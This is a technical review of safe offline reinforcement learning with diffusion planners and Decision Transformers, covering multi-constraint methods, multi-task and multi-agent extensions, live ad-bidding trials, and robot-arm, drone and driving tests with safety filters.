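In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025), Lu and colleagues trained more than 6,000 models to test the parts of a diffusion planner systematically. Transformers did better than the U-Net, the network that Diffuser uses. This agrees with Lo's suggestion that Diffuser's weak maze results come from its network rather than from diffusion. Some apparent limits of diffusion planning may therefore be limits of one early design.

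Lu and colleagues also found that generating plans without guidance and picking the best could beat guiding them towards high reward. These results concern only reward, but unguided sampling is also attractive for safety because it avoids the reward gradient that pushed Chen and colleagues' planner over its limit.

An unguided planner produces safe plans only about as often as they occur in the log, which limits how well sampling many plans and selecting a safe one can work. If 5% of its plans are safe, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 samples is safe. If 30% of plans satisfy each of three independent constraints, only 2.7% satisfy all three, and it takes about 110 samples to have a 95% chance of finding one that does. The planner also needs an accurate way to recognise a safe plan.

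### Adding constraints

A Constrained Decision Transformer with m constraints needs a separate cost-to-go for each. With the state, action and return-to-go, that makes 3 + m tokens per step, so a window of K steps contains

$$n=K(3+m)$$

tokens. The table shows the consequences for a transformer with three layers, vectors of length 128 and a 50-step window. The last two columns imagine a log of 2,000 trajectories in which 20% match any one cost target, half are within any one limit, and the constraints are independent.

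| Constraints | Tokens per step | Multiplications per action | Trajectories that match every cost target | Trajectories within every limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 149 million | 400 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 195 million | 80 | 500 |
| 3 | 6 | 246 million | 16 | 250 |
| 10 | 13 | 708 million | fewer than 1 | 2 |

Going from one constraint to three increases the number of multiplications by 65% but reduces the number of exactly matching examples by 96%. Requiring a particular return as well would reduce that number further, which matters because the coverage theorem's error bound grows as matches become rarer. Treating each cost as a ceiling, as Boundary-to-Region does, slows this decline but doesn't stop it.

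Real constraints are rarely independent. The same careful trajectories may satisfy limits on both speed and collisions, which leaves more joint examples than estimated in the table. A maximum and a minimum speed leave fewer, because a trajectory that meets one is more likely to violate the other.

Ni, You and colleagues (2026) studied this case directly in *CORMA*, emphasising that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of n. At these sizes, however, attention accounts for only 28% of the total computation with three constraints and would not reach half until there were about 12. A designer could also avoid the extra tokens by packing everything about a step into one token, as in Kulak's model.

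CORMA replaces the transformer with Mamba, a state-space model. Instead of comparing all pairs of tokens, Mamba keeps a running summary h and updates it with each new token x:

$$h_t=\bar A\,h_{t-1}+\bar B\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t .$$

The matrices depend on the current token, so the network can learn what to keep and what to discard. Computation grows linearly with sequence length. CORMA takes 5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 8 for the Constrained Decision Transformer. Both are fast enough for a controller that acts 20 times a second.

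The more important change is that CORMA estimates the requested return, because a user who sets three limits can hardly know what return is compatible with all of them. For each constraint, a small expert network predicts a Gaussian distribution over achievable returns. To train it, CORMA takes the half of the logged trajectories with the lowest cost under that constraint, then keeps the fifth of those with the highest return. Each expert therefore needs examples that satisfy its own constraint, but they don't have to satisfy the others.

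A further network, the router, gives the experts weights αᵢ that add up to 1. If expert i predicts a mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the combined distribution has the mean

$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \alpha_i/\sigma_i^2}.$$

CORMA samples its return target from this distribution and passes it, with all the cost allowances, to the Mamba network that chooses the action.

Suppose the collision expert predicts 60 with a variance of 25, and the speed expert predicts 80 with a variance of 100. With equal weights, the combined mean is 64, which is too high if 60 is the most the robot can earn without too many collisions. Satisfying every constraint requires a value no higher than the lowest prediction, but a weighted average always lies between the predictions. The router can compensate by favouring the strictest expert, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 bring the mean down to 60.5,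 but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will do so.

Ni and colleagues first tested the method with two constraints, one on collisions or leaving the safe zone and one on high speed, and then added a third on low speed. Their score is the highest normalised cost, so a value above 1 means the robot exceeded at least one limit on average. The table shows the number of successes across three robots and five sets of limits.

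| Method | Within every limit, two constraints | Within every limit, three constraints |
|---|---|---|
| CORMA | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| CCAC | 15 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| CAPS | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| CORMA without experts and router | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| CORMA with a transformer instead of Mamba | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

CCAC and CAPS, which do not model sequences, did as well as CORMA with two constraints but lost most of their safety with three. The Constrained Decision Transformer was already unreliable with two. Simply adding a token for each new limit is therefore a poor way to handle several constraints. CORMA's experts and router helped most with three constraints, where removing them cut its successes from 11 to 3.

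In another test, Ni and colleagues deleted every trajectory that satisfied all the limits. CORMA still stayed within the limits on all 12 tasks, compared with five for the transformer version and one for the Constrained Decision Transformer. This is the best evidence that a method can learn to satisfy several limits together from examples that each satisfy only some of them. On the eight three-constraint tasks that also appear in the main comparison, the deletion lowered CORMA's average reward from 86 to 80.

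The test may be easier than it looks, because a trajectory that exceeded a single limit by 1% stayed in the log. CORMA could have imitated such a trajectory with a small correction, without joining parts of different trajectories. Its margins were also thin, with costs between 0.93 and 0.98. It would have passed three of the 12 tasks if the pass mark had been 0.95.

Ni and colleagues then tested combinations of limits that were not in the log. CORMA satisfied them on all nine tasks, while the Constrained Decision Transformer satisfied them on none. The new limits differed from recorded ones by at most about 5% on average, so a limit of 20 would become 19 or 21. On one drone task, the differences went up to 15%, and CORMA again stayed within each limit. Neither test covers larger changes, such as halving one limit and doubling another.

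The length of the history mattered too. Ni and colleagues varied it for the action network alone, on three tasks with three constraints each.

| Steps of history | Transformer, cost | Mamba, cost | Transformer, reward | Mamba, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.44 | 2.21 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| 20 | 1.61 | 1.42 | 80.7 | 77.6 |
| 30 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| 40 | 1.58 | 0.99 | 80.3 | 73.3 |
| 50 | 1.93 | 0.94 | 83.2 | 75.1 |
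| 60 | 2.24 | 0.97 | 85.6 | 74.6 |

Both networks became safer as the history grew to 30 steps. With longer histories, the transformer became less safe, while Mamba kept improving up to 50 steps. Mamba's average cost at 50 steps was 0.94, which does not fit well with the main comparison. There, CORMA without its experts and router had an average cost of 1.16 on the same tasks, although it is apparently the same Mamba network with the same 50-step history. A different requested return could explain the gap.

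The accompanying theorem shows how errors add up across constraints. It bounds the difference in expected cost between CORMA and an ideal policy, using the errors in the policy, the return target and each cost-to-go. With every error at 0.001, episodes of 200 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, the bound is about 120 for one constraint and 200 for three. The bound for three constraints is uninformative because 200 is already the highest possible cost.

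### Adding tasks

*CDCP* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one diffusion model on nine MetaDrive driving tasks. The model generates a short sequence of actions, and the controller carries out only the first. The model's input includes a written description of the road and traffic, a segment of a safe expert trajectory from the same task, and labels for the desired reward and cost. During training, the method adjusts the weight of each task so that easy tasks do not dominate.

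The cost limit was 25 for every task. Guan and colleagues adapted several single-task methods for comparison.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Highest mean cost on any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDCP | 270 | 23.1 | 25.2 |
| Earlier multi-task diffusion model with a cost label | 247 | 30.3 | 45.5 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer with a task label | 108 | 22.2 | 37.0 |
| Decision Diffuser with task and cost labels | 64 | 21.5 | 24.1 |
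| CPQ with a task label | −3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

CDCP earned the most reward and exceeded the limit on only one task, by less than 1%. The Constrained Decision Transformer had costs above 30 on all three easy roads, although its average looks safe. CDCP's costs also varied between runs. On the hard road with sparse traffic, its mean cost was 24.9 with a standard deviation of 8.3, so many results must have been above 25. Guan and colleagues also report results for the best model saved during each training run. Choosing that model by testing in the simulator would give an advantage that a purely offline learner does not have.

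A second experiment used six tasks for training and held out the three with dense traffic for testing. On the medium road with dense traffic, CDCP's cost rose from 18.8 when the task was in the training set to 22.4 when it was held out, while reward fell only from 238 to 230. This is a modest step beyond the model's training, because the training tasks included the same road type with lighter traffic and the model received an expert example from the new task.

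Comparing the two experiments also shows roughly how adding tasks affects performance. On the medium road with moderate traffic, training on nine tasks instead of six reduced reward from 244 to 237 and cost from 20.4 to 19.7. On the easy road with sparse traffic, both changed by less than 1%. Sharing a network among similar driving tasks therefore did little harm. All nine tasks used the same driving simulator, so the results are weak evidence about a network that must drive, fly and handle tools.

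### Adding agents

A team of robots is harder to keep safe than one robot because any member can cause a violation. If each of 20 robots independently has a 1% chance of a violation in an episode, the team has an 18% chance of at least one. The log also has to cover combinations of the robots' positions and actions, and the number of combinations multiplies with each added robot.

*MOSDT* (Xia and Xu, 2025) introduced a Decision Transformer for this setting and a benchmark with 18 tasks. All the agents share one set of network weights, so the number of parameters need not grow with the team. Sharing also stabilised training and raised returns by up to 38.4 times. To help each agent act on limited information, the network learns during training to reconstruct a combined view of all the agents' observations.

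MOSDT reduces the accumulated cost to a yes-or-no safety signal and merges it with the return, so it needs no separate cost token. However, an agent cannot tell from this signal whether it has an allowance of 1 or 20 left. Xia and Xu report that MOSDT achieves the highest returns on 14 of the 18 tasks and meets the safety requirement throughout, with 65% of the parameters that the Constrained Decision Transformer uses at run time. This comparison is between methods, so it does not show how quickly safety declines as a team grows. Shared weights may also make robots fail at the same time, since a situation that one misjudges is likely to mislead the others.

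### Model size or recorded safe behaviour

The evidence for expecting these controllers to scale like language models comes from reward measurements. Decision Transformers earned more reward as they grew, up to 200 million parameters on Atari and about 300 million across Kulak's environments, and more data usually helped. A larger network can also represent more tasks and rarer situations, which should reduce the imitation errors that sometimes make a controller exceed its limit.

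But better imitation cannot fix every cause of violations. In the example with a gamble that succeeds nine times in ten, a model that has learned the log perfectly always takes the gamble when asked for the best outcome. A larger network would be closer to that perfect model, and therefore more consistently unsafe. Making the network larger also doesn't add examples of careful driving at high speed if the log has none.

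Control also has no existing source of data comparable to the text on the internet. Even in simulation, where crashes do no damage, generating Kulak's log took 12 weeks on four servers, while training the main model took six days on two of them. Starting from a language model's weights brought no measurable improvement in Kulak's preliminary tests, so pretraining on text did not make up for the scarcity of control data.

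The constrained methods that did best are small. CORMA's action network has two layers of width 128, and its advantage over the Constrained Decision Transformer comes from how it sets the return target and processes the history. Training all its parts together instead of in stages raised the average cost on four tasks from 0.94 to 2.48, although the network was no smaller.

Recorded safe behaviour therefore seems to be the scarcer resource, though how scarce depends on the method. CORMA's deletion test suggests that a log does not need complete trajectories that satisfy every limit, as long as it has good examples for each limit separately. Recording careful behaviour near the limits is probably a better use of a fixed budget than a tenfold larger network. An experiment could test this by varying the amount of such data and the network size on the same tasks and counting violations.

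## Tests outside simulation

Advertising platforms have used diffusion planners to spend real money since at least 2023, and Decision Transformers since at least 2025. Only one of six published trials reports an absolute violation rate, and its planner violated about one in seven limits. On physical robots, the strongest safety result comes from diffusion-type policies with a separate safety filter. Without the filter, the policies were unsafe in every run. Driving planners have mostly been tested on recorded traffic that does not react to them.

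### Bidding as control under a spending limit

When someone opens a page with advertising space, the platform auctions the space. An automated bidder tries to win as much value as it can for an advertiser without paying too much. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-Bid*, write the problem as

$$\max \sum_i x_i v_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i c_i\le B,\qquad \frac{\sum_i x_i c_i}{\sum_i x_i p_i}\le\rho ,$$

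where x_i is 1 if the advertiser wins the i-th space and 0 otherwise, v_i is the value of the space, c_i is its price and p_i records a result such as a sale. The advertiser sets a budget B and a ceiling ρ on the average cost per sale.

The bidder sets a multiplier λ and offers λ times the estimated value of each ad space. With λ = 0.5, it offers 2 yuan for a space it values at 4 yuan. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (Mou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) divides the day into 96 steps of 15 minutes, and the bidder chooses a new λ at each step. The state usually includes the time and money left.

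The budget is a weak test of safety. Mou and colleagues point out that no sequence of actions can exceed it, because the platform stops bidding once the money runs out. But a bad controller can violate the limit on average cost, or the equivalent minimum return on spending.

PRO-Bid handles this limit by adding a cost-to-go token to a Decision Transformer. It starts the day with a cost-to-go of B and a return-to-go of B/ρ. With a budget of 1,000 yuan and a ceiling of 10 yuan per sale, it aims for 100 sales. If it spends 400 yuan on the first 30, it has 600 left for the other 70, which must then cost at most 8.57 yuan each on average. A bidder that overpays in the morning can still meet the limit by paying less in the evening.

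### Live trials on advertising platforms

Lin and colleagues trained the diffusion planner TREBI on 1.9 billion bidding records, then deployed it on an advertising platform for ten days. They evaluated it on 486 million records from 29,660 advertisers. Each advertiser set a minimum return on investment, and the planner's objective was to maximise total payments while keeping returns at or above that minimum.

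TREBI broke the limit in 14.7% of trajectories, compared with 22.9% for BCQ-Lag, and raised payments by 7.15%. TREBI's target distribution excludes every trajectory over the limit, so the live system fell well short of its design. The comparison favours TREBI because BCQ-Lag was trained for a single average budget, while real budgets ranged from 20 to about 2,000. BCORLE(λ) offers a fairer comparison because it adapts to different budgets without retraining. It broke the limit in 18.7% of trajectories and raised payments by 1.55%.

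*AIGB* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiffBid, which applies Decision Diffuser's design to a day's bidding. It is conditioned on a high return and can also take a label for whether the average cost stays within a limit. In a trial on Alibaba's platform from 1 to 8 February 2024, DiffBid and the value-based method IQL had equal budgets for 2,068 advertising plans. Compared with IQL, DiffBid increased the value of goods sold by 2.81% while spending 0.5% less. It took 0.2 seconds per request, compared with 0.07 for IQL, but this difference hardly matters when λ changes every few minutes.

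Later trials tested transformers. *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (2025) introduced GAVE, a Decision Transformer that also looks for better actions near the recorded ones. In the paper's five-day trial, GAVE and IQL each received 25% of every campaign's budget and traffic. Mou and colleagues tested AIGB-Pearl, in which a transformer plans the day's spending and a second network scores the plan. In a 19-day trial with 6,000 advertisers and the budget as the only constraint, AIGB-Pearl increased sales by 3.0% over DiffBid and 3.3% over a Decision Transformer. Mou and colleagues also ran a larger trial that set a minimum return on spending.

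*Beyond Single-Episode Optimization* (2026) describes SWAG-Bid, which plans across several days. The paper compares it on the shopping site AliExpress with the Decision Transformer already in production there.

| Bidder and rival | Trial | Main gain | Change in keeping to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREBI, BCQ-Lag | 10 days, 29,660 advertisers | payments +7.15% | violations 14.7% instead of 22.9% |
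| DiffBid, IQL | 8 days, 2,068 plans | sales +2.81% | not given |
| GAVE, IQL | 5 days, campaigns with a cost limit | conversions +3.6% | share within the limit +1.9% |
| AIGB-Pearl, DiffBid | 22 days, 300,000 advertisers | sales +5.1% | not given |
| PRO-Bid, production reinforcement learning | 7 days, 10% of traffic | sales +7.07% | compliance +6.18% |
| SWAG-Bid, production Decision Transformer | 21 days, 10% of traffic | sales +3.42% | share within the limit +2.02 points |

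AIGB-Pearl's average return on spending rose from 4.68 to 4.70, but an average does not show how many advertisers missed their own targets. PRO-Bid's figure is also hard to interpret because it is a relative improvement. It could mean that the share of campaigns meeting their limits rose from 70% to about 74%, which would reduce violations by a seventh, or from 90% to about 96%, which would reduce them by more than half.

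Absolute violation rates are available from simulated auctions. On the public benchmark AuctionNet, Wu and colleagues found that PRO-Bid exceeded its cost limit in 23% of episodes, the Constrained Decision Transformer in 40%, a plain Decision Transformer in 46% and DiffBid in 73%. Removing PRO-Bid's cost-to-go token raised its rate from 23% to 29%.

DiffBid's result there is surprising because DiffBid had sold more than IQL in Alibaba's live trial, yet here IQL scored much higher overall and exceeded the limit in only 29% of episodes. The simulator may misrepresent live auctions, or Wu and colleagues may have run a weaker version of DiffBid than Alibaba did. In either case, simulated scores are a poor guide to how these bidders rank on a live platform.

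The live gains need some caution too. People at the platforms helped develop and test many of these methods, and companies have little reason to publish failed trials. Bidders can also affect each other's results. SWAG-Bid's trial assigned each campaign entirely to one group, so campaigns in different groups could compete for the same ad space. A sale that moves from the control group to the test group increases the measured gain without increasing total sales. Splitting the traffic within each campaign, as GAVE's trial did, reduces this problem.

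Even so, these trials show that sequence models can learn from real logs and keep working for weeks in a changing market. They provide much less evidence about physical safety. SWAG-Bid's limit applies to a seven-day window, so later days can make up for a bad one, and a platform can refund an advertiser who paid too much. If a robot injures someone, moving carefully afterwards does not undo the harm. A 15% violation rate may be tolerable in advertising, but it would rule out almost any use near people.

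### Robot arms and drones

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested a safety filter called PACS on a Franka robot arm. The arm took blocks from a person's hand, sorted blocks while a person reached for others on the same table, and put a fork into a mouth. In the measured feeding runs, the mouth was a hole in a printed face. The policies had learned from 50 demonstrations per task, with no cost labels or safety constraint. Three of the four tests used a diffusion policy, and the fourth used SmolVLA, which generates actions by flow matching.

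PACS checks the arm's motion up to 1,000 times a second. Each time, it calculates everywhere the arm and the person could be if the arm continued briefly and then braked along its intended path. If this motion passes, the arm continues; otherwise, it brakes using the last stopping motion that passed. The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop, which a series of individually safe plans does not ensure.

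The policy is much slower than the filter. It carries out six 33-millisecond actions from each plan, so it replans about every 0.2 seconds. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 40 centimetres in that time, compared with 2 millimetres between filter checks.

Each row in the table compares 30 runs without the filter and 30 with it.

| Task and policy | Success, filter off | Success, filter on | Time in an unsafe state, filter off | Time in an unsafe state, filter on |
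|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% | 0% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% | 0% |

Every run without the filter included an unsafe state, and no run with it did. In the sorting task, a state was unsafe if the arm was moving when contact with the person was possible. In the other two tasks, which allow gentle contact, a state was unsafe if the arm could have hit the person with too much energy. This measure is much stricter than counting collisions, and it is also the condition that PACS enforces.

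Even with no violations in 120 runs, the true violation rate could be as high as about 2.5% per run. The formal guarantee is stronger, but it assumes limits on how fast a person can move, how wrong the sensors can be and how far the arm can stray from its path.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies*, instead built obstacle avoidance into the denoising. Their policy outputs a series of small movements a₁, a₂, and so on, so the arm's position after i steps is

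$$p_i=p_0+a_1+\dots+a_i .$$

If h_i is the gradient of the obstacle cost at position i, the correction to movement j is

$$g_j=-(h_j+h_{j+1}+\dots+h_H),$$

where H is the number of planned steps. An obstacle at the fifth position therefore changes all of the first five movements, and the arm starts its detour early. Earlier methods corrected each position separately, which could push one point out of the obstacle without producing a usable path around it.

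In 140 trials on a real robot arm, with seven arrangements of tasks and obstacles, the new method completed the task without a collision 105 times. Guidance that corrected each position separately succeeded eight times. A trial failed if the arm hit something or did not finish, so at most 25% of the new method's trials had a collision. The framework has no separate safety filter and assumes that obstacles stay still in known positions. It protects only one reference point at the end of the arm, so an elbow could hit something.

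*Muninn* (2026) tests the timing of a diffusion planner on hardware, in flights of a very small quadrotor called a Crazyflie. The planner produced a new path ten times a second, and a tracking loop sent position targets from the latest path to the onboard controller 100 times a second. The test counted a collision whenever the drone entered an enlarged zone around an obstacle, so some of the collisions may have been near misses. *DroneDiffusion* (2026) instead checks each generated path every 2 centimetres against a scan of the surroundings, so its collision rate is for planned paths, not actual flights.

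Decision Transformers with safety constraints appear not to have been tested on hardware. Liu et al. and Bai et al. tested their methods in simulation, so the live evidence comes from advertising. It shows that a cost-to-go token can work with real feedback, but an advertising platform has an exact record of its spending, while a robot has to detect its own constraint violations.

### Recorded traffic and a test vehicle

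Most driving tests use real logs without a real car. The benchmark nuPlan starts from a recorded scene and puts the planner in control of one vehicle. In non-reactive mode, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In reactive mode, simulated drivers respond to the planner's vehicle. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports tests in both modes.

Non-reactive traffic can make a planner look worse or better than it is. If the planner brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. If the planner pulls out in front of another car, it may avoid a crash only because that car happened to slow down in the recording.

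*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) introduced Diffusion Planner. It scored 89.9 out of 100 on a standard set of nuPlan scenes and 76.0 on a harder set, both with non-reactive traffic. It took 0.04 seconds per plan, fast enough for 20 decisions a second.

Diffusion Planner did much worse in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which tested it on 16-second drives in three regions. The planner replanned every half second, and the other road users again moved as recorded. A drive failed if the car stalled, left the road, broke a traffic rule or caused a collision. Diffusion Planner succeeded in 56.8% of drives, while the rule-based planner PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7%. Both planners received the true positions of the objects in view, so detection errors cannot explain the gap. Diffusion Planner's 43% failure rate is not a collision rate, because stalls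 also count as failures.

*An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that, as of March 2026, researchers had tested Diffusion Planner and several similar methods only on replayed data or in simple simulators. None of the tests ran the planner inside production driving software with real-time deadlines.

Some planners have since been tested on the road. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) describes runs on a Pixkit 3.0, an electric vehicle less than 3 metres long. The base planner ran with either of two sets of additional weights, one of them trained on human judgements of which plans were better. A third set had not yet run on the vehicle. Software limits the Pixkit to 40 km/h (about 11 m/s), and a car braking at 6 m/s² from that speed needs only about 10 metres to stop. The speed limit makes any planner on this vehicle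 safer, so a good record at 40 km/h would be weak evidence of safety at higher speeds.

### Crediting the planner or the filter

When a robot has several layers of control, it can be hard to tell which one prevented an accident. Römer and colleagues could tell in their tests because they kept the policy the same and changed only the filter. The filter prevented the violations, while the policy was mostly responsible for completing the tasks.

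In other systems the diffusion model plays an even smaller part in safety. *Warm-Starting Collision-Free Model Predictive Control With Object-Centric Diffusion* (2026) uses a diffusion model only to suggest a starting trajectory. A conventional optimiser then enforces the collision constraint as it turns that trajectory into a plan, and a good starting trajectory can help it find a solution faster. The tests include a real robot.

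Driving scores are similarly ambiguous, because a complete system can score well even if its planner is weak. An earlier planner, Diffusion-ES, scored 92 on nuPlan when a language model filtered its proposed trajectories and 50 without it. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* reports that other diffusion planners also got much worse without a language model or rule-based corrections.

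The choice of filter also affects how well the planner works. In the sorting task, Römer and colleagues compared PACS with a filter based on control barrier functions, which pushes the arm away from the person. The arm completed the task in 80% of runs with PACS and 43% with the other filter. The barrier-function filter often moved the arm into positions absent from the demonstrations, and the policy had trouble recovering. PACS slows the arm but keeps it on its intended path. The policy's inputs do not include speed, so slowing the arm does not make them unfamiliar.

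A constrained planner might still be useful behind a reliable filter, because safer proposals should make the filter intervene less often. Researchers could test this by running the same planner with and without its constraint, each with the filter on and off, and counting violations and interventions. If the constraint reduced violations only when the filter was off, it would be useful behind the filter only for reducing stops and speeding up work. It would be protecting against cases that the filter misses if it also reduced violations with the filter on.
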